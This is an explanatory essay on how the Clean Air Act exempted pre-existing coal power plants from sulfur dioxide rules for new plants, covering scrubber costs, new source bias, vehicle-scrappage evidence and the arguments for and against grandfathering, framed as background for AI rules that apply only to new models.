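# Clean Air Act grandfathering of old power plants: what it did, and what it implies for AI rules that cover only new models

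## The two sets of rules for new and old power plants

The Clean Air Act is the main United States law on air pollution. Congress passed its modern form in 1970 and amended it in 1977 and 1990. It requires coal-fired power plants built after certain dates to meet strict national limits on sulfur dioxide. Existing plants were exempt from these limits unless their owners substantially modified them, and many kept running for decades. Economists and lawyers still disagree about how much the exemption prolonged the plants' lives and what the consequences were. The same questions apply to any rule that covers only newcomers, including an AI rule that covered only newly released models.

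Economists call this vintage-differentiated regulation, in which a rule's strictness depends on when the regulated thing was made or entered the market. Grandfathering is the form in which existing units are fully exempt from the new rule. The word comes from Jim Crow-era voting laws, when states raised barriers to voting but exempted anyone with a grandparent who had been eligible to vote, which in practice meant white citizens. Today the practice appears in building codes, zoning, tax law and car emission standards.

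### Sulfur dioxide and the two ways to cut it

Coal usually contains 0.5% to 5% sulfur, which combines with oxygen when the coal burns and leaves the chimney as sulfur dioxide. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), the main empirical study of the exemption, reports that the coal richest in sulfur comes from the Appalachian and Illinois basins. It also reports that coal-fired generation released around 16 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990, about 70% of the national total.

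Breathing sulfur dioxide even briefly can harm the respiratory system, and people with asthma, especially children, are the most sensitive to it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Act, says in *Sulfur Dioxide Basics* that sulfur oxides also react with other compounds in the air to form fine particles that penetrate deep into the lungs, and that they contribute to haze and acid rain. *Trading Grandfathered Air*, by the energy and environmental lawyer Brian Potts, draws on a 2002 congressional hearing to put deaths from all types of power plant pollution at about 30,000 a year.

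A plant owner can cut sulfur dioxide by burning cleaner coal or by cleaning the exhaust. American rules use British thermal units (Btu) for heat, and it takes about 83 pounds of a typical good coal, at 12,000 Btu per pound, to supply a million Btu. Each pound of sulfur makes two pounds of sulfur dioxide, so those 83 pounds release about 5 pounds of the gas if the coal is 3% sulfur and a little under 1.2 pounds if it is 0.7% sulfur. But low-sulfur deposits lie far from many plants, and moving coal can cost more than the coal itself.

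Power plants remove sulfur dioxide from their exhaust with a scrubber, or flue gas desulfurization unit. A wet scrubber sprays the exhaust with a slurry of water and limestone or lime inside a tower. The sulfur dioxide dissolves into the droplets and reacts with the alkaline material. The slurry falls to the bottom, and the treated gas leaves through a mist eliminator. The plant then disposes of the remaining solid or, if it is gypsum, can sell it. About 85% of American scrubbers were wet, according to EPA's *Air Pollution Control Technology Fact Sheet* (2020), whose cost figures date from 2001. Dry scrubbers use a thicker slurry or a powder. They are cheaper and smaller but usually remove less sulfur dioxide. The common spray-dry design removes 85–95%, compared with 90–98% for a wet scrubber.

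Sorrels, Baynham and colleagues (2021) give those removal rates in *Wet and Dry Scrubbers for Acid Gas Control*, a chapter of EPA's cost manual. They estimate that a wet scrubber for a 500-megawatt unit costs about $244 million in 2016 dollars, or nearly $490 per kilowatt of capacity. The installed costs that owners reported to the Department of Energy averaged $114 million but varied enormously. Adding a scrubber to a plant built without one, known as retrofitting, typically costs 30% more than including it in a new plant of the same size and design. The difference depends on how much free space the site has and whether the owner must rebuild ducts or the stack.

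Wet scrubbers cost much more per kilowatt at small units than at large ones. In 2001 dollars, EPA put the capital cost at $100 to $250 per kilowatt for units above 400 megawatts and $250 to $1,500 for smaller ones. Removing a ton of sulfur dioxide cost $200 to $500 at the large units and $500 to $5,000 at the small ones.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimated that a scrubber cost between $74 and $169 per kilowatt when the strict rules were new, depending on the coal and the location. The total capital cost of a plant with two 500-megawatt units was $808 to $990 per kilowatt, so the scrubber made up very roughly a tenth to a fifth of it. A scrubber also needs reagent, maintenance and waste disposal, and it uses some of the plant's own energy. Bialek and colleagues cite an increase of around 2% in the fuel burned per unit of electricity. The capital cost of a dry scrubber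 has risen 48% over the figures published in 2016, according to EPA's *SDA FGD Cost Development Methodology* (2024).

### The rules of 1970 and 1977

The 1970 Act regulates outdoor air quality and, separately, emissions from individual new plants. For outdoor air, EPA sets national ambient air quality standards for six pollutants, including sulfur dioxide. Each standard is a maximum concentration that every part of the country must meet. EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Key Historical Court Decisions Shaping EPA's Program Under the Clean Air Act*.

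The states are mainly responsible for meeting these standards. Within three years of a new or revised standard, each state must send EPA a state implementation plan, which sets out the emission limits, timetables and monitoring it intends to use to meet or maintain the standard. EPA may not reject a plan for being too strict or economically infeasible, so states have wide freedom to decide which polluters make the cuts. They have less freedom over total emissions because, as Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains, if one type of source pollutes more, others must pollute less.

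New plants also face New Source Performance Standards (NSPS), federal emission limits for newly built or modified plants of a given type. EPA sets each limit at the level achievable with the best system of emission reduction that is "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. The limits are the same nationwide, so a company gains less by choosing to build in a state with lenient rules.

The first such standard for large coal boilers allowed 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of heat. (A boiler burns coal to make steam for a generator, and one plant may have several.) The standard applied to boilers whose construction began after 17 August 1971, a date given in the rule titles listed in EPA's *Amendments to New Source Performance Standards (NSPS)* (2007). By the arithmetic above, coal with about 0.7% sulfur meets the limit without equipment to remove sulfur dioxide, and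 Potts notes that plants usually complied by burning low-sulfur coal.

The amendments of 1977 brought a much tougher regime for later plants. For utility boilers begun after 18 September 1978, the 1.2-pound ceiling stayed and a removal requirement came on top of it. The plant had to take out a percentage of the sulfur dioxide that its coal would have released untreated. Under the eCFR's *Standards for sulfur dioxide (SO2)*, the online text of the federal regulation, that percentage is 90%, or 70% if what leaves the stack is below 0.60 pounds per million Btu. (The current text also accepts some alternatives, such as a flat limit of 0.15 pounds.)

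A plant begun after the 1978 cutoff must reduce its emissions even if it burns low-sulfur coal. Coal that would release 5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu untreated needs a cut of at least 88% to bring it under 0.60 pounds. Coal that would release 1.2 pounds met the 1971 standard without treatment, but the newer plant must still remove 70% of that and emit no more than 0.36 pounds. Buying cleaner coal was therefore no longer enough to comply, and Bialek and colleagues describe the requirement as equivalent in practice to a mandate to install a scrubber.

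The eCFR's *Applicability and designation of affected facility* also limits the rule by size. The rule covers only units that can burn fossil fuel at a rate of more than 73 megawatts of heat input, which is about 24 megawatts of electricity for a unit that converts a third of its heat. Boilers in factories and commercial buildings came under similar rules later, in 1984 for those above 29 megawatts and in 1989 for those above 2.9.

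EPA went on tightening the standard for later plants, and each time left the earlier ones where they were. For a coal-fired utility boiler that nobody has since modified, the federal limit depends on its date in this way:

| Construction began | Federal new-source limit on sulfur dioxide | Usual way to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 17 August 1971 | None (state limits only) | Depends on the state |
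| Up to 18 September 1978 | 1.2 lb per million Btu | Low-sulfur coal |
| Up to 28 February 2005 | 1.2 lb per million Btu, plus 70–90% removal | Scrubber |
| Up to 3 May 2011 | 95% removal, or at most 1.4 lb per megawatt-hour | Scrubber |
| After 3 May 2011 | 97% removal, or at most 1.0 lb per megawatt-hour | Scrubber |

### New Source Review permits

The 1977 amendments also created a permit programme called New Source Review (NSR). An owner must get a permit, usually from a state or local agency, before building a major source of pollution or making a major modification to one. The permit's requirements depend on the air quality around the site.

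Where the air already meets the national standards, the plant must install the "best available control technology", which EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2015) defines as the greatest emissions reduction achievable once the agency has considered energy, environmental and economic impacts. The applicant must also model the project's effect on local air, and the public may comment and appeal.

The rules are stricter in nonattainment areas, where the air fails a national standard. The plant must achieve the "lowest achievable emission rate", which is the strictest limit in any state's plan for a similar source or the strictest that any such source has met in practice, whichever is stricter. The owner must also secure offsets, which are cuts at existing sources at least as large as the new emissions. Offsets could be expensive. Bialek and colleagues cite 2001 prices of $6,000 to $7,667 for each ton per year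 of sulfur dioxide. Owners faced delays in both kinds of area, as permits for new coal boilers took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014.

The removal requirement of up to 90% is formally a performance standard, not part of NSR. It belongs to Subpart Da of the federal air regulations (scope defined in 40 CFR 60.40Da), which EPA lists under the NSPS. The two programmes overlap, because an NSR permit can never be less strict than the applicable performance standard and most power plants built under the newer rules face both. Bialek and colleagues use "New Source Review" for both programmes, including the scrubber requirement, and the published version of their study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), does the same. Their "effect of NSR grandfathering" is therefore the combined effect of escaping the removal requirement and the permits.

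### What the exemption covered, and for how long

Federal law did not require a coal boiler begun before the 1978 cutoff to have a scrubber, or an NSR permit to keep running, however much it emitted. Boilers begun between August 1971 and the cutoff still had to meet the 1.2-pound limit, but older ones did not. Congress had arguments based on cost, fairness and politics for exempting existing plants. In 2007, Potts estimated that over 60% of power plants were wholly exempt from many of the Act's requirements and that only about a quarter had fully up-to-date controls.

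The exemption had no expiry date. It ended only if the owner made a major modification, meaning a physical or operational change that raised emissions enough to count as significant. The plant then had to meet the same standards as a new one. Litigation over which changes qualified went on for years.

State plans still regulated old boilers that were exempt from the federal rules for new plants. These plans covered new boilers too, and either capped sulfur dioxide emissions per million Btu or limited the sulfur in the coal. Some states set separate limits for single counties, plants or even boilers. According to Bialek and colleagues, state limits were generally more lenient than the federal ones, but in some states they were strict enough to be costly for an exempt boiler. The advantage of being old therefore varied a good deal from place to place.

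In 1990 Congress added a cap-and-trade programme for sulfur dioxide, which limited total emissions and divided that limit into allowances that plant owners could buy and sell. Owners had to hold enough allowances to cover each plant's emissions, so those who could cut emissions cheaply had a reason to do so and sell their spare allowances to those who could not. The programme covered the largest boilers first and later all those above 25 megawatts, including exempt ones. Owners of old boilers now paid for their sulfur dioxide emissions, at a price that ranged from one cent to $860 a ton, but they could still choose between buying allowances, burning cleaner coal and installing a scrubber. Over time, many owners of exempt boilers switched coal or added scrubbers.

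Legislators expected the exemption to matter only briefly. In 1977 people expected a coal plant to have an economic life of about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Yet over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, when the youngest was at least 41 years old. Bialek and colleagues calculated that share by matching federal survey records with a list of boiler ages from a Missouri utility proceeding.

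*The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, by the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke in The Regulatory Review, gives similar figures for generating capacity. By 2012, more than three-quarters of the nation's coal capacity was over 30 years old, almost 40% was over 40, and close to 20% was over 50. Revesz is a critic of the exemption and co-wrote the boiler study, but the ages are not in dispute. The 30-year forecast was plainly wrong, though it could have been wrong for reasons that had little to do with the law. If coal plants can cover their costs for longer than 30 years, many of these boilers would have outlasted the forecast even if old and new plants had faced the same rules.

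## The case that exempting old plants backfires

Critics of the exemption hold that the law helped make the 30-year forecast wrong, because it made new plants more expensive and exempted old ones. Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues debated the point at the Environmental Law Institute in *Grandfathering Coal* (2016). Revesz argued that if a new plant must spend upwards of $100 million on scrubbers and an old one need spend nothing comparable, running the old one becomes much more attractive.

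Economists call this advantage new source bias. Howard Gruenspecht worked out its logic for car emissions in the early 1980s. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins reviewed the later research in a discussion paper, *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005), and a law journal article, *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). Nash and Revesz, in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), applied the argument to the law on old and modified plants. They argue that exempt plants stay open longer than they would with no environmental regulation, and longer still if owners may modernise them without meeting the new-plant standards. Revesz and Lienke, in *Struggling for Air* (2016), built a history of the Act around the same idea.

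### When it pays to replace an old plant

In The Regulatory Review, Revesz and Lienke imagine a utility deciding whether to replace its one ageing plant. A new plant would get more electricity from the same fuel, which would lower running costs, but the utility would have to pay to build it. A pollution rule that covers only new plants makes replacement less attractive, because the scrubber adds to the construction bill and its operating costs reduce the savings. Academics call this the "old plant effect".

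A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the old plant costs *c* dollars to run per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity at the start, and wear adds *g* dollars each year. A new plant costs *K* dollars per MWh, which covers fuel, upkeep and a share of construction. The owner has already paid for the old plant's construction, so only its running cost counts. It pays to keep the old plant until its running cost, *c + gt* in year *t*, reaches *K*. That happens in year

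*t = (K − c) / g*

Now let a law add a control cost of *a* dollars per MWh to new plants and nothing to old ones. The owner waits until the running cost reaches *K + a*, so retirement comes in year

*t = (K + a − c) / g*

and the rule has delayed it by *a/g* years.

With illustrative values of *K* = 60, *c* = 30, *g* = 1 and *a* = 10, an owner facing no rule retires the plant in year 30, when its running cost reaches $60 per MWh. If a rule covers only new plants, the owner keeps it running until year 40. During those ten extra years, each MWh costs $60 to $70 to make, although a new plant without a scrubber could have made it for $60.

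Stavins reaches the same result from standard investment theory, without assuming that one owner compares an old plant with a new one. In a competitive market, firms add new machines until the last one just breaks even. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, they must earn more net revenue to break even. Owners of old machines also receive the higher revenue, and they retire a machine only when its maintenance cost rises to match what it earns. So the rule prolongs the life of an old plant even if its owner never intended to build another.

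The delay depends on the gap between what new and old plants must spend on controls. If the law also requires a retrofit costing *r* dollars per MWh at the old plant, the delay shrinks to *(a − r)/g*. With the usual 30% premium for a retrofit, *r* would be $13, and the owner would retire the plant in year 27, three years sooner than with no rule. A state limit that cost an exempt plant $4 per MWh would cut the delay from ten years to six. The ten-year figure therefore describes a plant in a lenient state better than one in a strict state.

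The retrofit calculation treats *r* as a yearly charge that stops when the plant closes. In practice, owners pay much of it up front and cannot get that money back by closing the plant. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, argues that expensive control equipment gives owners a further reason to keep a plant running, because they want to recover what they paid.

The delay also depends on what the owner could build instead. If a gas-fired plant, which needs no scrubber, could supply the power for $65, the owner would switch in year 35 and never wait until 40. Location matters as well. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, point out that an owner with lightly regulated counties nearby has less to gain from clinging to an exempt plant, since the replacement can go there. (For sulfur dioxide the nationwide scrubber requirement narrowed this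 difference.)

The delay is longer when a plant wears out more slowly. If *g* is halved to 50 cents, the plant lasts 60 years with no rule and 80 with one, so the same $10 scrubber cost delays retirement by 20 years. Stavins therefore expects the most trouble where equipment wears out slowly and technology does not quickly make it obsolete, as with power plants and buildings.

The formula assumes that the owner bears the control cost, which fits American utilities of the 1970s and 1980s rather badly. State commissions set the rates of most utilities and typically let them pass such costs on to customers, so their owners cared less about *a*. Stavins infers that new source bias grew stronger as states deregulated their electricity markets, which implies that it was weaker just after the strict rules began.

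### What owners do with an exemption

An owner who closes an exempt plant loses the exemption and cannot transfer it to a new plant. In Hsu's example, a full set of pollution controls adds about 25% to the capital cost of a 600-megawatt coal plant, raising it from roughly $600 million to $750 million. A retrofit would almost certainly cost more, so he values the exemption at $150 million or more. He expects the owner to patch up the plant for as long as possible and to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists to defend its status.

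In The Regulatory Review, Revesz and Lienke emphasize lobbying. They describe the exemption as a continuing benefit that its holders work to preserve and widen, although legislators may hope that exempting existing plants will reduce opposition. Established firms with no plans to expand can also benefit from the strict rule for new plants because, as Stavins observes, higher costs for new entrants act as a barrier to entry.

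Owners can also prolong an exemption by rebuilding the exempt plant. In the example, suppose an overhaul lowers the old plant's running cost by $5 per MWh, net of the cost of the overhaul. The owner then retires the plant in year 45 instead of year 40. This is what Nash and Revesz mean by magnification, and it is why the Act applies the new-plant standards to major modifications. Critics of that provision say it deters useful repairs.

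A rule on new plants can also change how much owners run their existing plants. Utilities ordinarily give the most hours to the plants that are cheapest to run, and scrubbers raise running costs. In *New Source Review Under the Clean Air Act Ripe for Reform*, published in the magazine Resources, Gruenspecht and Stavins report that utilities cut output from their new, scrubbed coal units at off-peak times while older units ran at full capacity. An old plant that would have stayed open anyway can therefore pollute more because newer plants have scrubbers. The retirement formula omits this effect, so it understates the bias.

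### From longer lives to more pollution

Keeping an old plant open worsens the air only if the old plant is dirtier than whatever would have replaced it. Suppose the old plant emits 20 pounds of sulfur dioxide per MWh, a new plant without controls emits 12, and a new plant with a scrubber emits 2. Output stays constant for 60 years. For each MWh of yearly output, the emissions in pounds are:

| | Years 0–30 | Years 30–40 | Years 40–60 | Total |
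| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 600 | 120 | 240 | 960 |
| Rule on new plants only | 600 | 200 | 40 | 840 |
| Rule on new plants, and old plants retrofit at the start | 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 |

For the first 30 years the rule on new plants changes nothing, because nobody builds one. Between years 30 and 40 it makes the air dirtier, because the old plant still emits 20 pounds per MWh when an uncontrolled successor would have emitted 12. That adds 80 pounds over the decade. From year 40 the scrubbed plant emits 10 pounds a year less than the uncontrolled one would have. Cumulative emissions stay higher than they would have been without the rule until year 48, and by year 60 they are 120 pounds lower.

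More generally, a rule on new plants raises total emissions above the no-rule level when

*d × (old − new) > (H − d) × (new − controlled)*

Here *d* is the delay in years, and *H* is the number of years from when the plant would have closed without the rule to the end of the period. The other terms are the emission rates of the old plant, a new plant without controls, and a new plant with controls. The left side is the extra pollution during the delay, and the right side is the pollution the controls prevent afterwards. In the example, the left side is 10 × 8 = 80 and the right side is 20 × 10 = 200, so total pollution falls.

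The numbers needed to reverse that result are not absurd. The total rises if controls cost more than about $16.70 per MWh, which makes the delay longer than 16 years and 8 months, or if they remove less than a third of a new plant's emissions. Hsu, though a firm critic of the exemption, thinks longer plant lives are unlikely to outweigh scrubbers that remove 85–90% of the sulfur dioxide. He considers a net increase entirely possible for pollutants with less effective controls.

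The condition can hold only if new plants would be cleaner than old ones even without controls, which Stavins calls the typical situation. If a new plant without controls were as dirty as the old one, the left side would be zero, and a rule on new plants could not raise emissions through delay in any year. This may be true for sulfur dioxide from coal plants. Stavins cites work by Joskow and Schmalensee showing that the fuel efficiency of coal plants stopped improving in the 1970s. Two boilers that burn the same coal with the same efficiency release about the same amount of sulfur dioxide per MWh, whatever their ages.

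Growing demand for electricity weakens the argument further. Suppose the utility in the example had also needed a second plant at the start. The rule would have immediately cut that plant's emissions from 12 pounds to 2, and that saving of 10 pounds a year would have outweighed the extra 8 pounds in each of the bad years. The rule is most likely to backfire in an industry that mostly replaces old capacity rather than adding more.

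### More pollution than what?

In the example, whether the exemption raised emissions depends on the comparison. When the rule covered only new plants, emissions were 840 pounds, which is 120 less than with no rule and 720 more than with a rule that covered old plants too. A good deal of the quarrel over the Clean Air Act comes from not stating the counterfactual, the alternative used for comparison.

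Most critics are comparing grandfathering with the broader rule, not with no regulation. At the Environmental Law Institute, Revesz called the Act "clearly a good thing" that would have been better without grandfathering, though he did not want identical standards for old and new plants. Gruenspecht and Stavins conclude that air quality can end up worse than it would have been if the rules had not discouraged firms from investing in cleaner plants. In Resources they call the programme "environmentally counter-productive", which a reader could easily mistake for a claim that it was worse than no regulation. In his survey, Stavins writes that such rules may leave the environment worse off than no regulation only "in some limited cases". Nash and Revesz do make a comparison with no regulation, but their claim is about how long plants stay open. In the example, the old plant stays open ten years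 longer than it would with no rule, and total emissions still fall.

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, models the effect of a stricter standard for new plants with the exemption left in place, separately from the effect of abolishing the exemption. Each owner in his model decides every year whether to scrap a boiler, which would end its exempt status. A stricter standard makes that status more valuable, so owners scrap fewer exempt boilers. Emissions still fall in his simulations of American power plants, because the investment that owners forgo would have gone into new coal boilers. The exemption could therefore have raised emissions while the strict standard for new plants lowered them.

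The critics' case is stronger on cost than on emissions. In the example, with costs undiscounted and again measured per MWh of yearly output, the rule on new plants costs $250 more than no rule over the 60 years. Scrubbers account for $200 of that. The other $50 goes to keeping the old plant running through its last decade, which adds 80 pounds of pollution. Overall, the $250 removes 120 pounds, at about $2.08 a pound. Retrofitting the old plant at $13 per MWh, and replacing it in year 27 with a scrubbed one, costs about $685 but removes 840 pounds, at 82 cents a pound. Even scrapping the old plant on the first day and building a scrubbed one would cost only $1.25 a pound.

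The gaps can be much larger in real programmes. Gruenspecht and Stavins give the case of combined heat and power, in which a factory burns gas in a turbine to make electricity and uses the waste heat in its own processes. Modern turbines emit little nitrogen oxide, yet New Source Review required further controls on the exhaust. Byron Swift, whose analysis they cite in Resources, put the cost at more than $25,000 per ton removed, 25 to 75 times the cost of the same cut from existing sources. Some of that excess comes from requiring a particular kind of equipment, and Stavins concedes that this effect is hard to separate from the effect of treating new sources differently.

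Stavins judged in 2005 that empirical studies had confirmed that these rules delay replacement and raise the cost of controlling pollution. He thought the studies had confirmed in only some cases that the rules also hold back environmental progress.

### The first numbers, from cars

Emission limits for cars also apply by model year, so each tighter limit exempts the cars already on the road. Gruenspecht's *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) examined the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits that took effect for new cars in 1981. Stavins describes the study's method and results.

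The owner of a broken-down car faces a choice much like the utility's. Scrapping it makes sense if the repair costs more than it adds to what the owner could sell the car for. Suppose the car would be worth $1,500 repaired and $300 as scrap, and the repair costs $1,300. The owner would spend $1,300 to gain $1,200, so he scraps it. If higher new-car prices push buyers towards used cars and the repaired car is now worth $1,700, the gain rises to $1,400. The owner then repairs the car, and an old car with weak emission controls goes back on the road.

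To calculate the effect on emissions, Gruenspecht estimated statistically how strongly scrapping and new-car sales respond to prices. He combined those responses with a separate estimate of how much the 1981 limits added to the cost of a car, and calculated how the mix of old and new cars would change. He found that new-car sales would be 2–5% lower over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher over the first four years, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions would fall throughout. Six years after the limits took effect, emissions of all three pollutants would be below the baseline, and by 1990 carbon monoxide would be 4.5% below it and hydrocarbons 15%.

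The paper was published in 1982, so its later figures, including those for the 1990 car fleet, are forecasts from the model. Gruenspecht was studying a tightening of existing limits, so "higher" means higher than if the older, looser limits for new cars had stayed in force. As in the power plant example, his result is a period of extra pollution followed by a lasting improvement. The extra pollution was small and brief because cars wear out quickly. Stavins warns that for power plants the "short term" is very long.

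Gruenspecht later found a case in which the improvement might not have come. In 1990 California required carmakers to include zero-emission vehicles among the cars they sold there from 1998. In a 2001 analysis that Stavins summarises, Gruenspecht calculated that carmakers would spread the cost over their other models and that new-car purchases would fall by 2–3%. The average new car would have been only slightly cleaner, and extra emissions from older cars would have more than cancelled the gain. The inequality above describes this combination of a real delay and little improvement in the new units.

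Later research supports the mechanism, now called the Gruenspecht effect, but generally finds that it offsets only part of what a standard achieves. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that a 10% rise in the value of used cars reduces scrapping by about 7%. In their model of fuel economy standards, delayed scrapping cancelled 13–16% of the expected fuel savings.

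The fullest study of exhaust limits is *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, which Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues published in 2023. New American vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than new ones did when the limits began in 1967. The researchers compared California's limits with the federal ones, and compared vehicle classes, model years and pollutants. They attribute between half and all of the decline to the limits. Yet most of the pollution in any year comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which the limits barely affect.

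Their model of the car market accounts for owners keeping old cars longer because new ones cost more. Even so, introducing the limits of the 2000s one year earlier would have been worth $20–30 billion to society. Jacobsen and colleagues also modelled an annual registration fee based on the damage from each vehicle's pollution. The fee brought gains of around $300 billion when it applied to vehicles of every age, mainly because owners scrapped their oldest cars. Charging it only on new vehicles left society worse off than having no such fee.

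## The case for exempting existing plants

In the retirement example, a scrubber cost only 30% more at the old plant than at a new one, and the owner had decades to pay for it. The simplest defence of the exemption is that many real plants faced a larger extra cost or had less time to pay for it.

### Controls cost more at an old plant

The owner of an old plant pays more for a scrubber and has fewer years to earn the money back. Having fewer years can matter more than the higher price. Sorrels and colleagues estimated that a wet scrubber at a 500-megawatt unit would cost $244 million. If the unit runs at 70% of capacity and the owner pays 7% interest, that comes to about $6.40 per MWh over 30 years but $19.40 over five.

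The capital cost of removing a ton of sulfur dioxide depends on how much sulfur the coal contains. Suppose the unit burns 10 million Btu per MWh and the scrubber removes 90% of the sulfur dioxide. With 3% sulfur coal, the capital cost per ton is about $285 when spread over 30 years and $860 over five. With coal clean enough to meet the 1.2-pound limit, it is about $1,190 and $3,600, because there is much less sulfur to remove. These figures exclude running costs.

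In the debate between Revesz and colleagues, William Bumpers, a lawyer who represents owners of ageing coal plants, put the cost of controls at $500 million for a 600-megawatt plant. That is more than $800 per kilowatt, compared with less than $490 in the EPA manual. In 2016 he saw no way to justify such spending on a 35- to 40-year-old plant below 250 megawatts that had to compete with cheap gas. He also thought that a rule for every plant in 1970 would have been wasteful, because many plants without controls were in areas that met the national air standards even after EPA tightened them, and the rule would have forced cuts that those standards did not require.

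The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that emissions do the same harm whether they come from an old source or a new one. Evidence also suggests that most old plants could have afforded pollution controls. Synapse's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), a study for state utility regulators, estimated that the exemption saved existing coal plants roughly $9 billion a year. Holding them to standards comparable to those for new plants would have cut sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by about 75% without closing many units. In a 2006 analysis, the National Academies assumed that boilers below 100 megawatts were unsuitable for a scrubber retrofit, but the boilers it excluded for that reason made up only about 6% of coal capacity. High retrofit costs are a good reason to go easier on small plants and those about to close, but a poor reason to exempt a large boiler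 that burns high-sulfur coal and has decades left to run.

### What owners could fairly expect

Owners built the old plants under the rules of the time. Defenders of the exemption argue that changing those rules afterwards is unfair and will deter later investors. A policy that eases the effect of such a change is called transition relief. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, traces the term to scholarship on tax reform and applies it to any public policy that compensates people for a change in the law.

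Hsu rejects both halves of the argument. He says investors in power plants forecast decades ahead and could reasonably foresee some environmental rules. A regulator cannot tell an owner who sincerely relied on the old law from one who rushed to build before it changed. The fairness argument also leaves out companies that had planned a plant but not yet begun it.

Shavell (2008), an economist at Harvard Law School, also disputes the point about investors in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. A firm that meets a pollution standard pays nothing for the harm its remaining pollution does, so it already has too much reason to build, and discouraging it a little does no harm. But Shavell offers a better argument for exemptions, based on what firms have already done to comply.

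He imagines a firm that buys a safety device before anyone knows how harmful its activity is. In the next period everyone learns the size of the harm, and the law could now require a better device. The old one still works, so replacing it costs the full price of the new device but brings only the extra protection. Let *p₁* be the risk of an accident with the old device, *p₂* the risk with the new one, *h* the harm and *x* the new device's price. The firm should keep the old device if

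*x > (p₁ − p₂) × h*

Suppose a firm's old safety device leaves a 7% risk of an accident, and a new one costs $20,000 and leaves a 5% risk. If an accident does $700,000 of harm, replacing the old device prevents $14,000 of harm on average, so it isn't worth the cost. A new firm with no device should still buy the new one. This is Shavell's basic reason for treating existing and new firms differently.

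Other costs can reverse the answer. Upkeep and resale value favour replacing the old device, while the disruption of a changeover favours keeping it. With upkeep *m*, resale value *s* and changeover cost *t*, the firm should keep the old device if

*x + t − s − m > (p₁ − p₂) × h*

Shavell works through several cases. At the higher level of harm, the appropriate new device costs $22,000 and leaves a 4% risk. The table gives the second-period cost of each choice, including expected harm:

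| Harm | Circumstances | Keep old device | Replace it | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $700,000 | No other costs | $49,000 | $55,000 | Keep |
| $700,000 | Old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $58,000 | $55,000 | Replace |
| $700,000 | Old device would sell for $10,000 | $49,000 | $45,000 | Replace |
| $900,000 | No other costs | $63,000 | $58,000 | Replace |
| $900,000 | Changeover costs $8,000 | $63,000 | $66,000 | Keep |
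| $900,000 | Renovation cuts changeover cost to $1,000 | $63,000 | $59,000 | Replace |

Coal plants only partly fit this model. Shavell reasons that their existing equipment already reduces pollution, so new controls would reduce it only slightly more. That is reasonable for a boiler that burns low-sulfur coal under a strict state limit, but not for one that burns high-sulfur coal without a scrubber. Shavell treats such a case separately, reasoning that a firm that took no precaution has no past compliance to count, so the only reason left to exempt it is the extra cost of a retrofit.

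Higher retrofit costs and shorter remaining lives justify exempting old plants only in a fairly narrow range of cases. A scrubber is worth requiring at a new plant if its benefits exceed its cost. If a retrofit costs 30% more and the old plant will run as long as a new one, exempting the old plant makes sense only when the benefits of a scrubber at the new plant are between 1 and 1.3 times its cost. If the old plant has ten years left and the new one has 30, the upper limit rises to about 2.3 times, at 7% interest. Above that limit, both plants should have scrubbers.

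Earlier legal scholars, notably Louis Kaplow, had opposed transition relief because people who expect protection from new laws stop preparing for them. Shavell accepts this argument for taxes and for strict liability, under which a firm pays for whatever harm it causes. He argues that it does not apply to standards, because the regulator chooses the precaution and can allow for future changes in choosing it.

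This requires a lot of trust in the regulator. Few owners faced any effective limit on sulfur dioxide before 1970, and owners chose their own sites and layouts. An owner who expected to need a scrubber could have left space for it to make the retrofit cheaper, but one who expected an exemption had no reason to. In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger find a similar problem with carbon, water and fish. Among the ways of allocating rights in a future market, they single out allocation by past use as having the worst effects before the market begins.

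An exemption can also undermine the standard for new plants, since a very strict standard achieves little if the exemption means few new plants get built. A regulator may therefore do better by setting the standard and the exemption together than by fixing the standard first. A milder standard for new plants with a less generous exemption for old ones might work better.

Kaplow and others would leave owners to insure themselves against changes in the law. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, answers that such insurance is largely unavailable because a new law causes losses to many firms at once. He concludes that new standards should be somewhat laxer than they would otherwise be, which is a much smaller concession than exempting old plants entirely.

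### Whether the Act could have passed without it

Bumpers thought it would have been politically impossible in 1970 to make every major polluter install controls at short notice. If so, the exemption looks much better, because the fair comparison is with no Act at all. Andreen (2012) reviewed state and local efforts before 1970, judged them fragmentary and generally ineffective, and contrasted them with remarkable progress under the Act.

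Controls on existing plants faced real political obstacles in Congress. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, a review of Revesz and Lienke's book, notes that Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, the Act's main sponsor, chaired only a subcommittee. Jennings Randolph of West Virginia chaired the full committee, and Harley Staggers, also of West Virginia, chaired its House counterpart. Oren finds it hard to imagine Randolph accepting controls on existing plants that would have endangered his state's coal industry.

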